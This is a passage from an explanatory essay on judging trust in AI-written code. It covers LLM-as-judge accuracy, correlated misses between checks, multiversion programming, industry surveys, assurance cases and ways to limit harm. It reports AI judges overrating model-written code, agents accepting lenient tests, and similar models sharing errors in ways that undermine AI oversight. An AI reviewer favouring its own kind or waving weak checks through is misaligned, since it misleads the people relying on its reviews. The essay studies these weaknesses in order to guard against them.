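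Users can avoid the copying by giving the test writer the request but not the code, preferably before the code exists. That doesn't help if both models misread the request, so the user should confirm at least the expected outputs for the borderline cases, as in TiCoder.

### How well models judge code

An AI reviewer often reads code without running it. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. The same eight models had written most of the functions, and people had written the rest. The judges saw the task description and the function, and the researchers compared their verdicts with test results. The researchers first dropped tasks with unreliable tests, including 26 Java tasks whose tests accepted an empty function or one that returned a fixed dummy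 value.

GPT-4-turbo was the best judge. The table applies the updating rule to its verdicts for a user who starts out 70% confident. The last row comes from a follow-up test. The researchers took functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted and made a harmless rewrite and a faulty copy of each.

| Functions judged | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Confidence after acceptance |
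|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72% | 50% | 77% |
| Python | 46% | 35% | 75% |
| Java, harmless rewrites and planted faults | 79% | 12% at most | 94% or more |

The judge was far better at noticing planted faults than mistakes in the original functions. A planted fault, such as a reversed comparison, probably stands out in otherwise good code, while a model's own mistakes tend to look plausible. A company that tests its AI reviewer only on planted faults may therefore trust it far too much.

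Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of wrong functions that the judges had accepted. In 37% of cases the judge had simply missed a fault, and in 32% it lacked information about the surrounding code. In another 27%, the task description was ambiguous, so the judge could misread it in the same way as the writer.

The paper also reports that judges overrate model-written code and underrate human code. It measures this as the share of functions a judge accepts minus the share that pass their tests. When GPT-4-turbo judged Java code, the difference was +0.41 for its own functions, between +0.19 and +0.35 for those of the other models, and −0.47 for human ones. Much of this gap arises because the researchers kept only tasks whose human solution passed the tests, so the score for human code could not be above zero.

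All the human-written functions were correct, yet GPT-4-turbo still accepted only 53% of them. It accepted 72% of correct functions overall, so it must have accepted more than 72% of the correct ones written by models. This gap could reflect a preference for the style of model-written code, but it could also reflect task difficulty. The human solutions covered every task, while the models' correct solutions were probably for the easier ones, which are also easier to judge.

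GPT-4-turbo dates from 2023, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of a current reviewer. Results from 2026 suggest that models do much better when they can run the code. Xie and colleagues' agent, for example, could do so and found faults in accepted contest programs. But the agents in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro objected to lenient tests less often than engineers did, so agents may still accept weak checks too easily. A company can test its own reviewer on a mix of old programs whose faults were found later and programs that have worked well for years.

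### What two checks are worth together

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of wrong programs. If their misses are independent, the second check misses 20% of the programs that got past the first, so 4% of wrong programs pass both. If the checks tend to miss the same programs, more get through. For miss rates m₁ and m₂ with a correlation of ρ, the share is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

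When both checks have the same miss rate m, this simplifies to m² + ρm(1 − m). With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, it gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. The table assumes that both checks pass every correct program and that 70% of programs are correct.

| Correlation between misses | Wrong programs that pass both checks | Confidence after both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 95% |
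| 1 | 20% | 92% |

With a correlation of 1, the second check adds nothing to the 92% that one check gives alone. With a correlation of 0.5, the second check misses 60% of the wrong programs that got past the first. The easiest way to measure the overlap is to collect wrong programs that passed the first check and count how many also pass the second.

Misses can be correlated even if the checkers never influence each other, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the wrong programs have obvious faults that two checks always catch, and each check independently misses 40% of the other half. Each check then misses 20% of all wrong programs. Both checks miss 16% of the harder half, which is 8% of all wrong programs, compared with 4% if their misses were uncorrelated overall.

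A shared misreading is worse, because no number of extra checks can remove it. Suppose 10% of wrong programs rest on a misreading that every AI checker shares, and the checkers are independent on the rest. If each checker misses 20% of all wrong programs, two together miss 11.1% and five together miss just over 10%. Five fully independent checkers with the same individual miss rate would miss only 0.03%. Once the shared misreading accounts for nearly all the remaining misses, asking the user one question is more useful than adding any number of AI reviews.

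Extra checks also reject more correct programs. If two independent checks each reject 10% of them, 19% fail at least one.

### Programs that fail together

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to get very reliable software by having several teams write the same program separately. The programs would run side by side and vote on each answer, so a mistake by one team would do no harm. Reliability estimates for such systems often assumed that the programs would fail independently.

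John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

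Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the million inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on roughly 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on some inputs as many as eight failed.

Some of the students made the same mistake. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer with a computer's limited precision. Other programs had different faults that showed up on the same awkward inputs, such as three points in a straight line.

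The experiment shows that programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs, so anyone who multiplies miss rates needs evidence that the misses are independent. Its factor of ten doesn't apply elsewhere, because it covered one programming task and used student programmers. It also doesn't show that a vote among several programs is useless.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

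Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. In addition, AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Neither study measured how often two models miss the same fault in a program, so neither supplies a value of ρ for code review. But their findings are a good reason not to assume that ρ is zero just because the reviewer comes from another company.

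Different kinds of checks are more likely to miss different bugs. A fuzzer doesn't use the request, so it doesn't share a model's interpretation of it. A replay of old orders compares the code's results with what the shop actually charged. A second AI review is still worth having when it costs a few cents, but it should raise confidence less than a check that could fail for different reasons.

### What teams do in practice

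The LeadDev survey of engineers and team leads in the United States and Europe suggests that many companies rely on overlapping checks. According to Inc. Russia, 47% said their companies have AI agents check code that the same systems wrote. LeadDev publishes articles and runs conferences for engineering managers, so it profits from interest in the subject, though it has less to gain than a company that sells code checkers.

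In the same survey, 82% said that people still review most or all AI-written code by hand. But 58% said that reviewers understand only the general idea of the code, and 11% said that reviewers mainly check whether it runs and passes its automatic tests. If a model wrote those tests, this last kind of review adds very little independent checking.

Only 22% said their companies count the faults found after release, while 30% track spending on AI tokens. A company that doesn't count missed faults can't estimate what share of faults its checks miss or how much those checks overlap. Just 14% reported clear and consistently applied rules for reviewing AI-written code.

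Time is part of the reason. In the survey, 45% called code review the main obstacle to releasing software on time. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), which covers a separate LeadDev report, also describes manual review as the bottleneck. Inc. Russia cites an August 2026 survey of 705 developers by BairesDev, a company that hires out software developers, in which 67% spent more time checking AI output than before.

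TestMu AI's survey of software teams suggests that AI review may have a downside. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports that 29% of teams that use a second model to judge code ship code they don't understand, compared with 15% of teams that don't use one. The article, which gives no sample size, also reports that 81% of teams have merged AI-written code they didn't fully understand. The 29% and 15% figures are far below 81%, so they must describe something narrower, perhaps how often it happens.

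The difference between 29% and 15% is only a correlation. An AI judge's approval may make people less careful, which would fit what is known about fluent explanations. But teams that already ship a lot of code they don't understand have more reason to buy an AI judge, and they may produce more AI-written code.

TestMu's chief executive concludes that an independent system should check everything the model produces. The advice is sensible, but he has a commercial interest in it, since Gartner lists TestMu AI among the vendors of AI-based testing tools. He says that teams that follow the advice release software with fewer faults, but those teams may also be more careful in other ways.

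### Combining unlike evidence in an assurance case

The formula for two checks works when both miss rates are known, but it gives no way to combine a proof, a replay of old orders and an owner's answer about what she wanted. Engineers who build aircraft, railways and medical devices combine such evidence in an assurance case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. It should also list the doubts that could defeat the argument, which the *Assurance 2.0* approach calls defeaters.

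For the online shop, the claim might be that the new program will charge every customer the right delivery fee. The argument is that it will if the written rule is what the owner wants, the function follows the rule, and the rest of the shop's code passes the function the right amount.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it | How to settle the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is what the owner wants | She confirmed the fees for €49.99, €50.00 and €50.01 | Orders from abroad may have a different fee | Ask her |
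| The function follows the rule | A proof for all amounts | The proof uses exact amounts, and the running program rounds them | Test the running program around €50 |
| The function gets the right amount | 3,000 old orders gave the same fees as the old program | None of those orders used a discount code | Replay orders with discounts |

The claim fails if any part fails, so more evidence for one part can't make up for doubts about another. If there is a 5% chance that the shop causes wrong fees by passing on the amount before discount, confidence in the claim can't exceed 95%, even with a perfect proof about the function. Settling the largest remaining doubt is usually the best use of the next hour. The table could include an AI review as further evidence for the second row, and list as a doubt that the reviewer may share the writer's misreading.

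How thorough the argument for trusting a program needs to be depends on the stakes. One sentence is enough for a script that renames photographs. For payroll software, the owner should want an answer to every doubt about whether payments will be correct, and someone other than the program's author should look for those doubts.

An assurance case can also give false comfort, because the people who write it usually want a favorable conclusion. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the safety case had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe. A model can now produce such a document in seconds, and it will read well even if nobody has looked seriously for reasons to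 doubt its conclusion.

### How to need less confidence

A user can also reduce the harm that an undetected fault would do. Suppose a program brings a benefit of B if it works and causes a loss of L if it doesn't. Using it is worthwhile on average if the probability c that it works satisfies

c > L / (L + B)

Suppose the script that renames holiday photographs saves €20 worth of work, but sorting out a ruined archive would cost €2,000. The user then needs to be 99% confident that the script works before she runs it. If she runs it on a copy of the photographs, a failure costs perhaps €5 worth of time, so 20% confidence is enough. She does have to check the result before deleting the originals.

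A sandbox has a similar effect. A program that has no network connection and can open only one folder can't send private files to anyone or damage the rest of the computer, whatever mistakes it contains. But a sandbox can't stop a program from giving a wrong answer. If the program miscalculates someone's tax, the error can still do harm when they send the result to the tax office.

In a staged release, a company first gives the new program to a small share of its users. Suppose the shop has 10,000 orders a day and 2% are for exactly €50. With a full release, the faulty delivery function would charge 200 customers the wrong fee every day. If the shop sends only 1% of orders through it, two customers a day pay the wrong fee. After three days and 300 orders, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one order has triggered the fault.

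If the shop picks the orders at random and all 300 fees are right, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. But the shop has to check the fees, for example against the old program's, rather than wait for complaints, since few customers complain when they pay too little.

Switching back to the old version limits how long a fault can do damage. To prepare, the company keeps that version ready, backs up its data before the change, and decides in advance who may switch back and under what conditions. TechRadar reports that only 13% of the teams in TestMu's survey had a procedure for responding to AI-generated errors in released software.

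Some actions, such as sending an email or disclosing a medical record, can't be undone. If a mostly harmless program has a few such actions, the user can let the program prepare them and have a person approve each one. The payroll program, for example, could draw up the month's payments without access to the bank account. Wrong payments are hard to spot from the list alone, so the person who approves them should compare them with last month's and look into any large difference.
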